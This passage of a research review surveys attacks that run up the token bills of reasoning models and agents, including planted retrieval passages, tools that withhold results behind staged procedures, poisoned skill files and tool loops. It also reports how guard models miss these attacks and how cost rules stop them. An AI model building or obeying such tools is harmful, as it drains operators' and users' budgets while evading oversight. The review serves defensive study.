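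The attacker needs to be able to add documents to the collection, but needs no access to the model's internals or the user's question box. Zhang, Jia and colleagues added one passage per question and tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of two datasets. These are the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts from several documents:

| Model | Reasoning tokens without attack | Reasoning tokens with attack | Increase in total tokens | Average increase per question | Accuracy without and with attack |
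|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21× | 25× | 50%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 7× | 21× | 57%, 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25× | 43× | 54%, 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10× | 22× | 50%, 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 8× | 13× | 72%, 81% |

The two columns of increases differ because the average per question gives a lot of weight to questions that the model normally answers with very little reasoning. If one question goes from 100 tokens to 4,000 and another from 4,000 to 8,000, the average increase is 21-fold, but total use less than triples. The increase in total tokens is the better guide to the bill, and it ranged from 5.32-fold to 24.72-fold across both datasets.

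The attack probably made answers more accurate because one of the claims in each planted passage contains the reference answer, next to other claims with slightly different numbers. The experiment shows that a model can do extra reasoning and still answer correctly, but it's weak evidence that an attacker who doesn't know the answer could achieve both.

The attacker in this experiment also knew the question. Zhang, Jia and colleagues wrote each passage for a particular question and checked that it was similar enough to that question for the application to retrieve it, and the application retrieved it every time. Knowing the question might be realistic for a support chatbot that repeatedly gets the same few questions. For a general search assistant, the attacker would have to guess what people will ask, and many planted passages would probably never reach a model.

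Asking the models to reason briefly reduced the attack's effect but did not eliminate it. With three such instructions, the models still produced 2.1 to 14.6 times the normal amount of reasoning on HotpotQA.

The attacker in Chatter Attack doesn't try to preserve accuracy, which fell on the 7-billion-parameter model from 99.4% to 70.4% on the grade-school questions and from 92.5% to 16.4% on harder ones. Miao and colleagues explain that many answers reached the maximum output length before the model gave a result. Accuracy isn't a useful measure in *Inducing Overthink*, because the edited problems may no longer have a right answer. A loss of accuracy matters little when the attacker is also the user, but someone who asked a real question would notice an answer that breaks off.

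### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are no longer current. Li and colleagues ran their tests in June 2025, and even the newer experiments include older models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the results here come from Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the GPT-6.2 models, so multiplying the measured answer lengths by today's prices gives only a rough estimate of what an attack would cost now.

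Newer models may be more exposed. Kumar and colleagues report that newer generations use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens and cost much more per token. Li and colleagues failed to attack many early models, including Llama 2, and suspect that these models couldn't write long enough answers. Llama 3.2 could, and the attack worked on it even though it isn't a reasoning model.

The trend is less clear in the results from *CODE*. Under attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced about a third more tokens than the older DeepSeek-R1. Its multiple was much smaller, 7 against 21, because it used four times as much reasoning when nobody was attacking it.

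## Experiments with tools that make agents run up costs over many turns

A maximum output length limits each call to the model, but an agent makes as many calls as its tools seem to require. An attacker who controls one of those tools can use it to keep giving the agent reasons to make another call. With each new call, the host also sends everything the tool has already returned.

### One run, call by call

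Zhang and colleagues give an example in *Persistent Billable State*. A user asks an agent to find a breach report for the first quarter of 2026. The agent calls a document search tool that the attacker controls. The tool returns a page that lists 200 partial matches and suggests continuing on page 2. The host adds this page to the history, so the provider bills for it when the model decides what to do next. The agent asks for page 2, and the next call to the model contains both pages.

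None of this looks unusual, because legitimate search tools also return partial matches and have further pages of results. The result is also in the host's expected format. The attacker doesn't have to tell the agent to ignore the user or do anything forbidden.

If each round (the agent's short request and the tool's padded result) adds 800 tokens to a first call of 1,000, the run matches the earlier 20-call example, which used 172,000 input tokens and cost 34 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price without caching. The first round accounts for 3 cents of that, because it is included in the input of all 19 later calls. A harmless tool might have returned a link to the report, making the round only 100 tokens long. The agent would then have answered on its second call, and the run would have used 2,100 input tokens and cost 0.4 cents.

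Nearly all of the cost in the padded run comes from input tokens. The model writes only a short request each time, perhaps 50 tokens, so an output limit of 4,096 tokens would never take effect.

An attacker can also use many calls to get more output. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if each call can output at most M tokens, an attack over n calls can produce up to n × M, compared with M for an attack on a single answer. They set M to 16,384 and used six tool calls, for a maximum of 98,304 output tokens. At Sonnet 5.5's price, that raises the maximum output cost from 16 cents to 98 cents, and a tool that prompted more calls would raise it further.

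### A tool that withholds its result

Zhou and colleagues start with a benign tool and change only text that the model reads, such as the tool's error messages and the descriptions of its inputs. The tool's name, function and final result stay the same. The new text presents the tool as a procedure with several stages. At each stage, the agent has to supply a long list whose only purpose is to use up tokens. If the agent abbreviates the list, the tool returns an error and requests it again. After the last stage, the tool returns what the original would have returned immediately.

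A search program looks for wording that a given model will follow. It makes one small edit at a time, tries the edited tool on a few questions and continues from the versions that do well. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't change the user's question, but the attack works only if the agent chooses the tool.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 questions from ToolBench and BFCL, two collections of tasks that require a tool. These are the results on BFCL:

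| Model | Output tokens, honest tool | Output tokens, altered tool | Multiple | Correct with honest tool | Correct and attack effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395× | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174× | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95× | 98.0% | 92.4% |
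| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88× | 98.5% | 82.7% |

Mistral Large had the highest multiple, 658, because it normally needed only 87 tokens. It wrote the least of any model under attack, and Seed-32B wrote over 50% more. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, Mistral Large's output under attack would cost 57 cents and Seed-32B's would cost 90 cents.

The last column counts a run only if the answer was correct and the agent went through the long procedure, so the share of correct answers under attack may have been higher than the column shows. Most users would have received the answer they wanted and, apart from the delay, had little reason to suspect the tool.

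Zhou and colleagues call the 658-fold increase an increase in cost, but it counts only output tokens, and the bill would probably grow by less. Suppose the first call has 1,000 input tokens, and an honest run takes two calls and costs half a cent at Sonnet 5.5's prices. A run under attack would take seven calls, six that use the tool and one that gives the answer. The output would cost 57 cents. Without caching, the input would cost about 41 cents, because the host would re-send each long list on every later call. The total of 98 cents is just under 200 times the cost of the honest run.

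Most of the amplification came from the staged procedure, not from the search for better wording. A version that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand already averaged 33,000 to 71,000 output tokens, depending on the model and dataset. The search made the attack more reliable. With Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench, it raised the share of runs that were both correct and expensive from 51.3% to 80.5%.

The attack also cut the throughput of an ordinary job on the same machines by about half on average, and by 66% in the worst case. It increased energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. These effects matter to operators who run their own models, as do those in the server tests with single prompts.

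These experiments all ran in a simulator, on questions that each involved one tool. The tools returned fixed placeholder data instead of contacting real services.

### The same idea in a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar staged procedure in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They hid it in a skill, which a user can install from a public registry, and presented it as a verification step that the data provider required. A script bundled with the skill checked the agent's lists and released the real result at the end. They ran it on three commercial models at three levels of intensity.

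The agents avoided much of the writing because OpenClaw gives the model a shell, where it can run a short program that produces the list. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this early on, while Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote out parts of the list itself. At the most intense setting, output was about 5 times normal for these two models and 16 times normal for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the simulator of Zhou and colleagues, the smallest increase was 66-fold. The models and requests were different, so the shell may not explain the whole gap, but the simulator's multiples are clearly poor estimates for an agent that can write code.

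Input still increased because each stage needed more calls and every call included OpenClaw's large standing context. This context contains the instructions for every enabled skill, even skills the agent doesn't use.

| Model | Normal input tokens | Input tokens under attack, at three settings | Multiple | Cost, normal and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363; 91,556; 218,697 | 4.3–16.4× | $0.02, $0.29 |
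| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523; 147,991; 154,844 | 2.7–2.9× | $0.01, $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792; 229,354; 310,394 | 3.8–5.1× | $0.19, $1.01 |

DeepSeek's input hardly changed between settings, because a program can produce a long list as easily as a short one. In Claude's most expensive run, the history filled the context window, the host condensed it, and the agent never returned the expected result.

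The costs in the table are upper bounds, because Dong and colleagues applied the full list price to cached input. About 95% of the input in Claude's failed run came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the list price, the run would cost about 21 cents instead of $1.01, and a normal request about 5 cents instead of 19. The attack would still multiply the cost by 4.5, compared with 5.4 at list price.

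These multiples compare the attack with a normal request made without the malicious skill. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the first version of *Clawdrain* reported a multiple of 6–7, and about 9 for a costly failure. The revised version replaces those figures with a range of 2.7 to 16.4 across three models.

Whether a user notices such an attack depends partly on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only brief progress messages, which the malicious skill can supply. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attack may go unnoticed until someone reads the logs or the bill. Dong and colleagues turned off scheduled runs in their tests to limit their own costs.

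### Six ways for a tool to enlarge the bill

Zhang and colleagues built one malicious tool that could follow any of six strategies. Each strategy enlarges the history that the host re-sends, the model's output or the number of turns. The researchers tested the tool on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B, with user messages only 2 to 10 tokens long.

The main comparison covers 243 executions, and the price analysis adds 13 more. Only 78 of these 256 sessions had a listed price above zero, so the dollar figures come from 69 attack sessions and nine benign ones:

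| Attack type | Enlarges | What the tool returns | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost | Above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | History | Steady padding and a reason to call again | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 |
| Polymorphic | History | Padding whose format and length vary | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 | 12 |
| Stealth | History | Small results at first, larger ones later | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 |
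| Adaptive | History | Padding that grows while the agent keeps calling | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 |
| Weaponised output | Output | Requests for long analyses and summaries | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 | 1 |
| Cross-tool | Number of turns | Referrals from one tool to another | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 | 2 |
| Benign sessions | – | Ordinary results | 9 | $0.01 | $0.03 | 0 |

Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, while the most expensive benign session cost $0.025. The median attack cost about 50 times as much as the median benign session. The direct attack was the most expensive, which makes sense because it isn't designed to look small. The cross-tool and weaponised output attacks had only three sessions each, which is too few to judge them.

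The attacks cost much more than the benign sessions partly because the nine benign sessions were so cheap. At list price, a normal OpenClaw request on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Dong and colleagues 19 cents, which is more than seven times the cost of the most expensive benign session here and more than many of the attacks cost. The costs of long research or coding tasks would probably overlap more with those of the attacks.

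The largest Cost Amplification Factor (CAF), the ratio of a session's total input to its first call's input, was 14,293, in a direct attack on Mistral Large. The very short user message helped keep the first call small. At that factor, a session with a first call of 100 tokens would use 1.4 million input tokens, costing $2.86 at Sonnet 5.5's price, and one with a first call of 1,000 tokens would cost $28.59. On Mistral Large, the median CAF was 24 for benign sessions and 4,337 for direct attacks, about 180 times as high.

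Repeated runs of the same attack often had very different results. The agent made only one call in at least half of the 11 polymorphic attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, but one run reached a CAF of 2,437. All nine direct attacks on this model ended within two turns, with an average CAF of 23. The stealth attack, which begins with small results, averaged 386. A stealth attack can therefore do more damage than a direct one if the direct attack makes the model stop early.

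Much of the difference between models came from how many turns the agents took. Across models and attack types, average CAF correlated with the average number of turns at 0.79. When attack and legitimate sessions all had four turns and four tool calls, the attacks cost at most 31% more after cache discounts. Padding adds little cost over four calls, so the attacker depends on the agent making many more.

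### Keeping, deleting or summarising old results

If re-sent results cause the cost, the host could stop re-sending them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three policies:

- **Full:** the host keeps every earlier result as the tool returned it.
- **Drop:** the host keeps the latest result and replaces earlier untrusted ones with a short marker that records where they came from.
- **Compress:** the host replaces results with short summaries of their facts, which it produces by fixed rules without another call to the model.

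The experiment had 144 planned sessions, with 12 tasks in each of two groups, each run with every policy on both Groq and Mistral. In one group, the tool kept repeating the facts found so far and added useless text. In the other, each step returned a different record that the agent needed for its final answer.

In the group with useless text, keeping everything cost 22.3% more than deleting and 21.2% more than summarising on Groq. On Mistral, it cost 35.9% more than deleting and 30.0% more than summarising. In the group with necessary records, deletion cut success to 2 of 12 tasks on each provider, but with summaries the agents completed 11 of 12 on Groq and 10 of 12 on Mistral.

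The agents ran each task again under each policy, so the experiment measures the policy's effect on the whole run, including any change in the agent's behaviour. In one case, deletion made the model write so much more that the session cost slightly more than with the full history.

The increase of 21.2–35.9% is far smaller than multiples in the hundreds, but it was measured in tiny sessions, where the median difference in cost was about a hundredth of a cent. Keeping the full history should add a larger share to the cost of a long run, because total input grows faster than the number of calls.

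The success of the summaries may be harder to reproduce with real tools. A fixed rule could pick out the exact facts in these tasks, but a real tool might return a long web page, and the host couldn't predict which sentence the agent would need ten calls later. An attacker could also disguise padding as facts.

### Poisoned skill files

A malicious skill can make a coding agent do extra work with the agent's own tools. In *SKILLBLOAT*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote 50 real skills so that the skills added quality checks, retries, reports or repeated file reviews to the task. Some of these steps used scripts bundled with the skill. The attacker needs someone to install the skill, but doesn't need to run a server that the agent contacts.

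For each skill, a language model wrote a version for each of 15 types of extra work. Zheng and Chen ran all 15, took the most expensive type and had the model rewrite the skill five more times, using feedback from the previous runs. They compared total tokens, input and output together, with the average of three runs of the original skill on the same task:

| Coding agent and model | Average of the best attacks | Median | Maximum | Tasks completed, original and attacked |
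|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3× | 4.9× | 71.6× | 76%, 80% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4× | 4.0× | 21.5× | 90%, 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1× | 6.1× | 75.9× | 86%, 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0× | 4.4× | 26.4× | 94%, 88% |

In one task, the user asked Codex with GPT-5.5 to sort the experiences in a meditation log under four Sanskrit principles. With the original skill, the agent ran three commands and returned a short table. With the worst version of the skill, it ran 28 commands and made 10 file edits, repeatedly revising its reports in response to made-up errors. Token use rose from 38,410 to 1,013,561, and the cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41. A language model judging the results still marked the task as completed.

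GPT-5.5's total cost across all the tasks rose from $133 to $464, or 3.5 times the original, while the average multiple per task was 6.0. The average was probably higher because cheap tasks had the largest multiples, as in the experiments with planted contradictions, so the 3.5 figure is again the better guide to how much a monthly bill would rise.

Choosing the most expensive of 20 runs also tends to exaggerate an attack's effect, because the amount of work the same agent does can vary between runs. With GLM-5, the average best multiple was 4.0 after the first 15 runs. Five more rewrites raised it to 5.2 without feedback and to 5.4 with feedback, so most of the improvement came from trying more versions.

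But luck probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Zheng and Chen took ten of the finished skills and tried each on three new inputs, again with GLM-5. On average, the skills kept 92% of their original multiple. An attacker could therefore develop a skill on test files and expect it to work on other people's files.

The larger model in each pair had the lower average, which may mean that stronger models resist unnecessary steps better, though two pairs are weak evidence. A smaller multiple on a more expensive model can still mean a larger bill.

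### Loops and missing limits

An agent can also get stuck between tools whose instructions each make sense on their own. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a tool that opens a database connection and instructs the agent to refresh the session immediately. The refresh cancels the connection, so the next step fails and the agent starts again without ever running the user's query.

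The danger depends on how the agent uses its tools. This study considers an agent more exposed when the model writes a program that calls the tools and the software automatically asks for a new program after each failure. If the agent calls tools one by one, a person can step in between attempts. This attack is easier to notice than the staged procedures above because the task fails.

*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies such cycles as a structural risk of combining third-party tools. Each call can look plausible even though the sequence repeats. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper reports up to 142 times as many tokens. A check that approves each call separately could miss such a loop, but a running total of tokens for the session would keep rising.

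Attackers may not need a malicious tool if the agent's own software lacks limits. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), attribute the problem to agents' lack of comprehensive controls on resource use. Their tool, AgentDoS, uses fuzzing, or running a program on many varied inputs to find ones that cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents. That suggests missing limits are common, but some of these flaws may exhaust a machine's resources without adding much to the token bill.

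### Why the multiples can't be ranked

In the search for the breach report, the size of the increase depends on the baseline and on what is measured. The 20 calls together used 172 times as much input as the first call, but 82 times as much as the honest run. If every reply had 50 tokens, the model produced 10 times as much output as in the honest run, and the total cost was 68 times as high.

| Study | What it counts | Baseline | Reported multiple |
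|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens, averaged over a set of questions | The same questions with the honest tool | 66–658× |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in one session | The first call of that session | Up to 14,293× |
| Zheng and Chen | Input and output tokens for one task | Average of three runs with the original skill | Averages of 5.4–10.1×, maximum 75.9× |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens, median of repeated runs | A normal request without the malicious skill | 2.7–16.4× |
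| Lee and colleagues | Tokens | Not given in the summary by Zhang and colleagues | Up to 142× |
| Luo and colleagues | Vulnerabilities | None | None; 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents |

Dollar amounts are easier to compare, although the studies used models with different prices. The meditation task cost $5.41, even though its multiple was only 26. The most expensive session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost less, at $3.40. The longest average output in the study by Zhou and colleagues would cost about a sixth as much as the meditation task at Sonnet 5.5's price. About 92 runs like the meditation task would use up a $500 monthly budget.

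## Detection experiments: cost rules compared with content filters

The meditation task cost $5.41 but still ended with a finished table, so the answer gave the user little reason to suspect an attack. To stop such a run, an operator needs a detector that can tell it from ordinary work before most of the money is spent. Most detectors for language models scan text for signs of an attack. In published tests, they missed nearly all runs of the most expensive attacks. Rules that count tokens, calls or dollars did much better, but they were tested against different attacks and in fairly easy conditions.

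### What each detector examines

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is. A small language model assigns each token in the text a probability based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 13 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 13 equally likely ones. Gibberish has a high perplexity, and the filter blocks any text above a threshold.

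A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, based on whether it contains harmful content. The text can be a prompt, an answer or the record of a whole run. In self-monitoring, the host instead asks the agent's own model whether the agent's behaviour looks suspicious enough to abort the task.

A cost rule uses the token counts that the provider returns with each call, the number of tool calls and the listed prices, and doesn't read the text. An attack that runs up the bill has to increase the token counts or the number of tool calls, however its text is worded.

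### Guard models and the altered tools

Zhou and colleagues tested all three text-based detectors on their altered tools, which make an agent write long lists before returning a correct result. For the perplexity filter, they scored the user's question and the tool's first response in each run and kept the higher score. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any description in the original, harmless tools. They repeated the test with three small models:

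| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from harmless tools | 59.3 | 38.6 | 93.7 |
| OverThink | 17.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Altered tools | 13.3 | 11.4 | 15.1 |

The altered tools scored far below the threshold and below OverThink, the attack that gives a model a decoy problem to solve. The threshold is loose because it depends on the single oddest tool description. But the attack's text is so predictable that a filter strict enough to block it would probably also block many ordinary tool messages.

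Self-monitoring and two guard models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, each flagged fewer than 3% of the attack runs, though they often flagged OverThink. Zhou and colleagues explain that the altered tools present the long lists as a required step in the user's task, so nothing prompts the agent's model to abort. The guard models check for unsafe content, and the long lists contain none. Checking the final answer doesn't help either, because it is usually correct.

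OverThink may have been easier to spot here than in its original form. Kumar and colleagues hid the decoy in retrieved documents, but the tasks in this test didn't retrieve any, so Zhou and colleagues put it in the user's question, where a planning puzzle looks out of place next to an unrelated request.

The detectors caught OverThink but missed the more expensive attack, which used altered tools. Across six models and two sets of tasks, OverThink averaged at most 13,053 output tokens per question, and a version spread over several calls averaged at most 15,426. Altered tools averaged between 57,255 and 90,298, while harmless tools averaged less than 1,300. A limit of 20,000 output tokens would therefore have stopped a typical run with an altered tool but not a typical OverThink run.

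Guard models that read the record of a whole run also produce their verdict only after the agent has done the work. A correct verdict can help the operator remove the tool, but it cannot recover the money already spent.

### A judge that looks for wasted reasoning

A guard model might miss these attacks because it isn't designed to check for them. Liu and colleagues tested a more suitable detector in their paper on ReasoningBomb, the attack that sends short puzzles to reasoning models. They asked GPT-4o whether a prompt appeared intended to cause excessive reasoning, and blocked the prompt if either GPT-4o or a perplexity filter flagged it. A second GPT-4o judge read only the first 2,000 tokens of the response, since the full cost would already have been incurred by the end.

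They ran the test on Qwen3-32B, with ordinary questions and several earlier attacks for comparison:

| Prompts | Average response, in tokens | Flagged by input filter | Flagged by output judge | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1,394 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 12,662 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
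| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100.0% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| OverThink | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The input filter caught every Engorgio and AutoDoS prompt. Engorgio's gibberish prompts drew responses of only 199 tokens. AutoDoS prompts averaged 5,215 tokens and drew responses less than half as long as those to the AIME questions. ReasoningBomb drew the longest responses and had the lowest detection rate of any attack.

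The output judge flagged 1.3% of the responses to ReasoningBomb's prompts and 1.1% of the responses to AIME questions (one of 90, from 30 questions run three times each), so it couldn't distinguish between the two. The judge was given the right question to answer, but a puzzle written to waste reasoning reads much like one written to test it. Liu and colleagues also trained their attack to keep its prompts close to natural language.

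A length limit would have done better, but one low enough to stop most of the attacks would probably cut off some of the maths as well.

### Four cost rules

Zhang and colleagues built a set of four cost rules that run in the host and decide whether the agent may make another call. The first limits the size of the prompt, the second limits how fast it grows, the third counts tool calls and the fourth adds up priced exposure, the running total at list prices. They tested three settings:

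| Rule | What it limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input tokens per session; per call | 20,000; 8,000 | 50,000; 20,000 | 200,000; 100,000 |
| Growth | Increase in input from one call to the next | 5,000, or 2 times the first call | 10,000, or 3 times the first call | 50,000, or 10 times the first call |
| Tool calls | Consecutive turns with tools; calls per turn; total calls | 3; 2; 10 | 5; 3; 15 | 10; 5; 30 |
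| Dollars | Priced exposure per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule has two parts. Let p₁ be the input of the first call and g the increase in input since the previous call. At the moderate setting, the rule fires if

g > 10,000, or (g > 3 × p₁ and g > 2,000).

The first part catches a very large tool result in any session. The second catches a result that is large for its session, and the 2,000-token minimum keeps the rule from firing on small results in sessions that start with a very short prompt.

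The earlier example, with a first call of 1,000 tokens and 800 more in each round, shows how the rules work together. The costs are for input tokens at Claude Sonnet 5.5's uncached price.

| Call | Input tokens | Growth | Total input | Total cost | Moderate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 0.2¢ | None fires |
| 2 | 1,800 | 800 | 2,800 | 0.6¢ | None fires |
| 3 | 2,600 | 800 | 5,400 | 1.1¢ | None fires |
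| 4 | 3,400 | 800 | 8,800 | 1.8¢ | None fires |
| 5 | 4,200 | 800 | 13,000 | 2.6¢ | None fires |
| 6 | 5,000 | 800 | 18,000 | 3.6¢ | Tool-call rule fires |

The growth rule never fires, because 800 tokens is below its minimum. The tool-call rule stops the run on the sixth consecutive turn with a tool, though it would also stop a harmless task of that length. Without the tool-call rule, the run would continue to the eleventh call, where the total input reaches 55,000 tokens and both the prompt-size rule and the dollar rule would fire.

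If each round added 4,000 tokens instead, the growth rule would fire on the second call. The leakage would be 1.2 cents, compared with $6.32 for the input of a full 40-call run.

The same arithmetic held in a live test. Zhang and colleagues ran five attack sessions on Mistral Small with a first call of 9,046 tokens. The second call was up to 11,431 tokens larger, bringing it to as many as 20,477, just above the moderate limit of 20,000 for one call. The prompt-size rule stopped all five sessions at that call. At the listed price of $0.15 per million input tokens, calls of these two sizes together cost 0.443 cents, close to the reported average leakage of 0.446 cents.

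These thresholds would probably also have caught the altered tools that the guard models missed. With Mistral Large, those tools led to an average of 57,255 output tokens over six tool calls, or about 9,500 per call. The host adds each list to the history, so if the first call had 1,000 input tokens, the second would have about 10,500. That is far more than three times the first call's input, so the growth rule would fire. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the run would have cost about 21 cents by the end of the second call, compared with 98 cents if it had continued to the end. A host that estimated the size of the second call before sending it could stop at about 10 cents.

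### Replaying recorded attacks

Most of the evidence for the four rules comes from replays. Zhang and colleagues took the token counts from past attack sessions and worked out when each rule would have fired, without making new calls to a model. Of 80 saved files, 52 had the call-by-call records that a replay needs. Those files contained 41 multi-turn attacks, and the rules would have stopped all 41 at each of the three settings.

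The growth rule fired first in 40 of the 41 attacks, and the prompt-size rule in the other. To see how much the growth rule contributed, Zhang and colleagues replayed one attack of each type with and without it, at the moderate setting:

| Attack type | Leakage with all four rules | Leakage without the growth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.2¢ | 15.1¢ |
| Polymorphic | 2.4¢ | 10.0¢ |
| Cross-tool | 12.8¢ | 12.8¢ |
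| Stealth | 2.0¢ | 12.8¢ |
| Weaponised output | 1.0¢ | 11.4¢ |
| Adaptive | 0.8¢ | 11.7¢ |

Without the growth rule, the other three rules still stopped every attack, but two to four turns later in five of the six cases. Removing any one of the other three made no difference to the leakage, but that doesn't mean they are useless, because the growth rule usually fired first.

I give the perfect score on the 41 attacks limited weight. The attacker in a replay can't react to being stopped, and the same team wrote the attacks and chose the thresholds. They withheld the code and the recorded sessions because of the risk of misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The user messages were also very short, which kept the first call small and made it easy for a tool result to exceed three or even ten times its size. Many real agents start with a much longer prompt. Tool descriptions alone can take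 up nearly 7,000 tokens, and if the first call has 7,000 tokens, a result has to exceed 10,000 to set off the moderate growth rule.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the rules live. The rules stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions across five combinations of provider and model, and a provider's own size limit blocked the other two before the rules did. In a separate test on Mistral, the rules blocked all 10 attack sessions and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish.

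The live tests show that a host can apply the rules before the next call, but they are weaker evidence of how much the rules save. On Cerebras, the direct attack cost $0.0032 per session with or without the rules, because the experiment ended even the undefended sessions after two calls.

All four rules together took a median of 4.4 microseconds per decision, excluding the time to count tokens or contact the provider. A guard model needs far more computation because it has to process the text of the run.

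### How often the growth rule fired on harmless runs

Zhang and colleagues ran 210 harmless scenarios on each of five combinations of provider and model, for 1,050 runs in all. The moderate growth rule fired in two runs (0.19%), one on GPT-4o-mini and one on Mistral Small. Both runs had unusually small first calls.

They then tried a variant that treats any first call below 768 tokens as if it had 768. Suppose a session starts with 600 tokens and a tool result adds 2,100. The original rule fires because 2,100 is more than three times 600, but the variant compares it with three times 768, or 2,304, and lets the session continue. The variant no longer fired on either harmless run, and average leakage in six replayed attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.1% of the attack's full cost. But they chose the variant after seeing the two false alarms, so the same runs can't test it independently.

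The variant's closest competitor was a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens. Both stopped all six attacks and fired on none of the 1,050 harmless runs:

| Rule | Average turn at which it stopped the attack | Average leakage | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rule with a 768-token floor | 2.33 | 5.1% | 0 of 1,050 |
| Fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens | 4.67 | 26.1% | 0 of 1,050 |

The growth rule's advantage is therefore speed. For an attack that would have cost $1.29, the median for the direct attacks, these percentages mean leakage of about 7 cents and 34 cents. An operator who wanted a simple rule could reasonably accept the difference if attacks were rare.

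The harmless runs were short, averaging only 3.2 turns. Of these, 66 had just one turn, so the growth rule could not fire on them. The 1,050 runs also repeat the same 210 scenarios, which makes them less informative than 1,050 different tasks would be.

How often the rule fires also depends on what the tools return. A single average web page (2,500 tokens) would set off the original moderate rule in any session that started with fewer than about 830 tokens. A research paper of 125,000 tokens would set off the rule at all three settings, whatever the size of the first call. An agent that reads papers would need a different threshold or a tool that returns papers in parts.

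The dollar rule performs worse on harmless work. In the price comparison with the attacks, all nine benign sessions stayed well below the moderate limit of 10 cents, but nine sessions are too few to set a limit by. In two sets of longer workflows, a fixed 10-cent limit stopped 9 of 24 runs and 7 of 60 runs before they finished. The 19-cent OpenClaw request from the previous section would also have exceeded this limit.

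### Reserving tokens before each call

The dollar rule acts only after a call crosses the limit, so one very expensive call can overshoot it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that avoids this by reserving tokens before each call. The host counts the input tokens, adds the maximum output length and sends the call only if the remaining budget covers the total. Afterwards, it returns any unused tokens to the budget.

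The defence applies to tasks that the operator has divided into subtasks in advance. Each subtask gets one token budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying or making a new plan. The host checks the business's records to decide whether a subtask is complete. For a refund, it would check the shop's order database and ignore any output from the agent or a tool.

The host sets the budgets using recordings of harmless runs. For each recorded subtask, it calculates the smallest budget, including the reservations, that would have let the subtask finish. It then takes a high value from the distribution of these minimum budgets, adjusts it using tasks left out of the first estimate, and adds 2%.

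Reservations make the budgets larger than normal use requires. Suppose a subtask takes three calls, each with 3,800 input tokens and 200 output tokens, and the maximum output per call is 16,000 tokens. The subtask uses 12,000 tokens in total. Before the third call, however, it has already used 8,000 and must reserve another 19,800 for that call's input and maximum output, so it needs a budget of 27,800. An attacker could use some of the 15,800-token difference.

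Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench, a public test set for agents. The comparison agent had the same division into subtasks but none of the new budgets or checks. These are the results with Qwen3.8-Flash at the strongest setting of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens per task with the defence | Change in success rate |
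|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Misleading text added to the history up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | –14 points |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | –3 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence helped most against the long tool result, where it cut token use by 77%. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cut use under this attack from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. It could save little against the false errors because they added only 22% to normal use.

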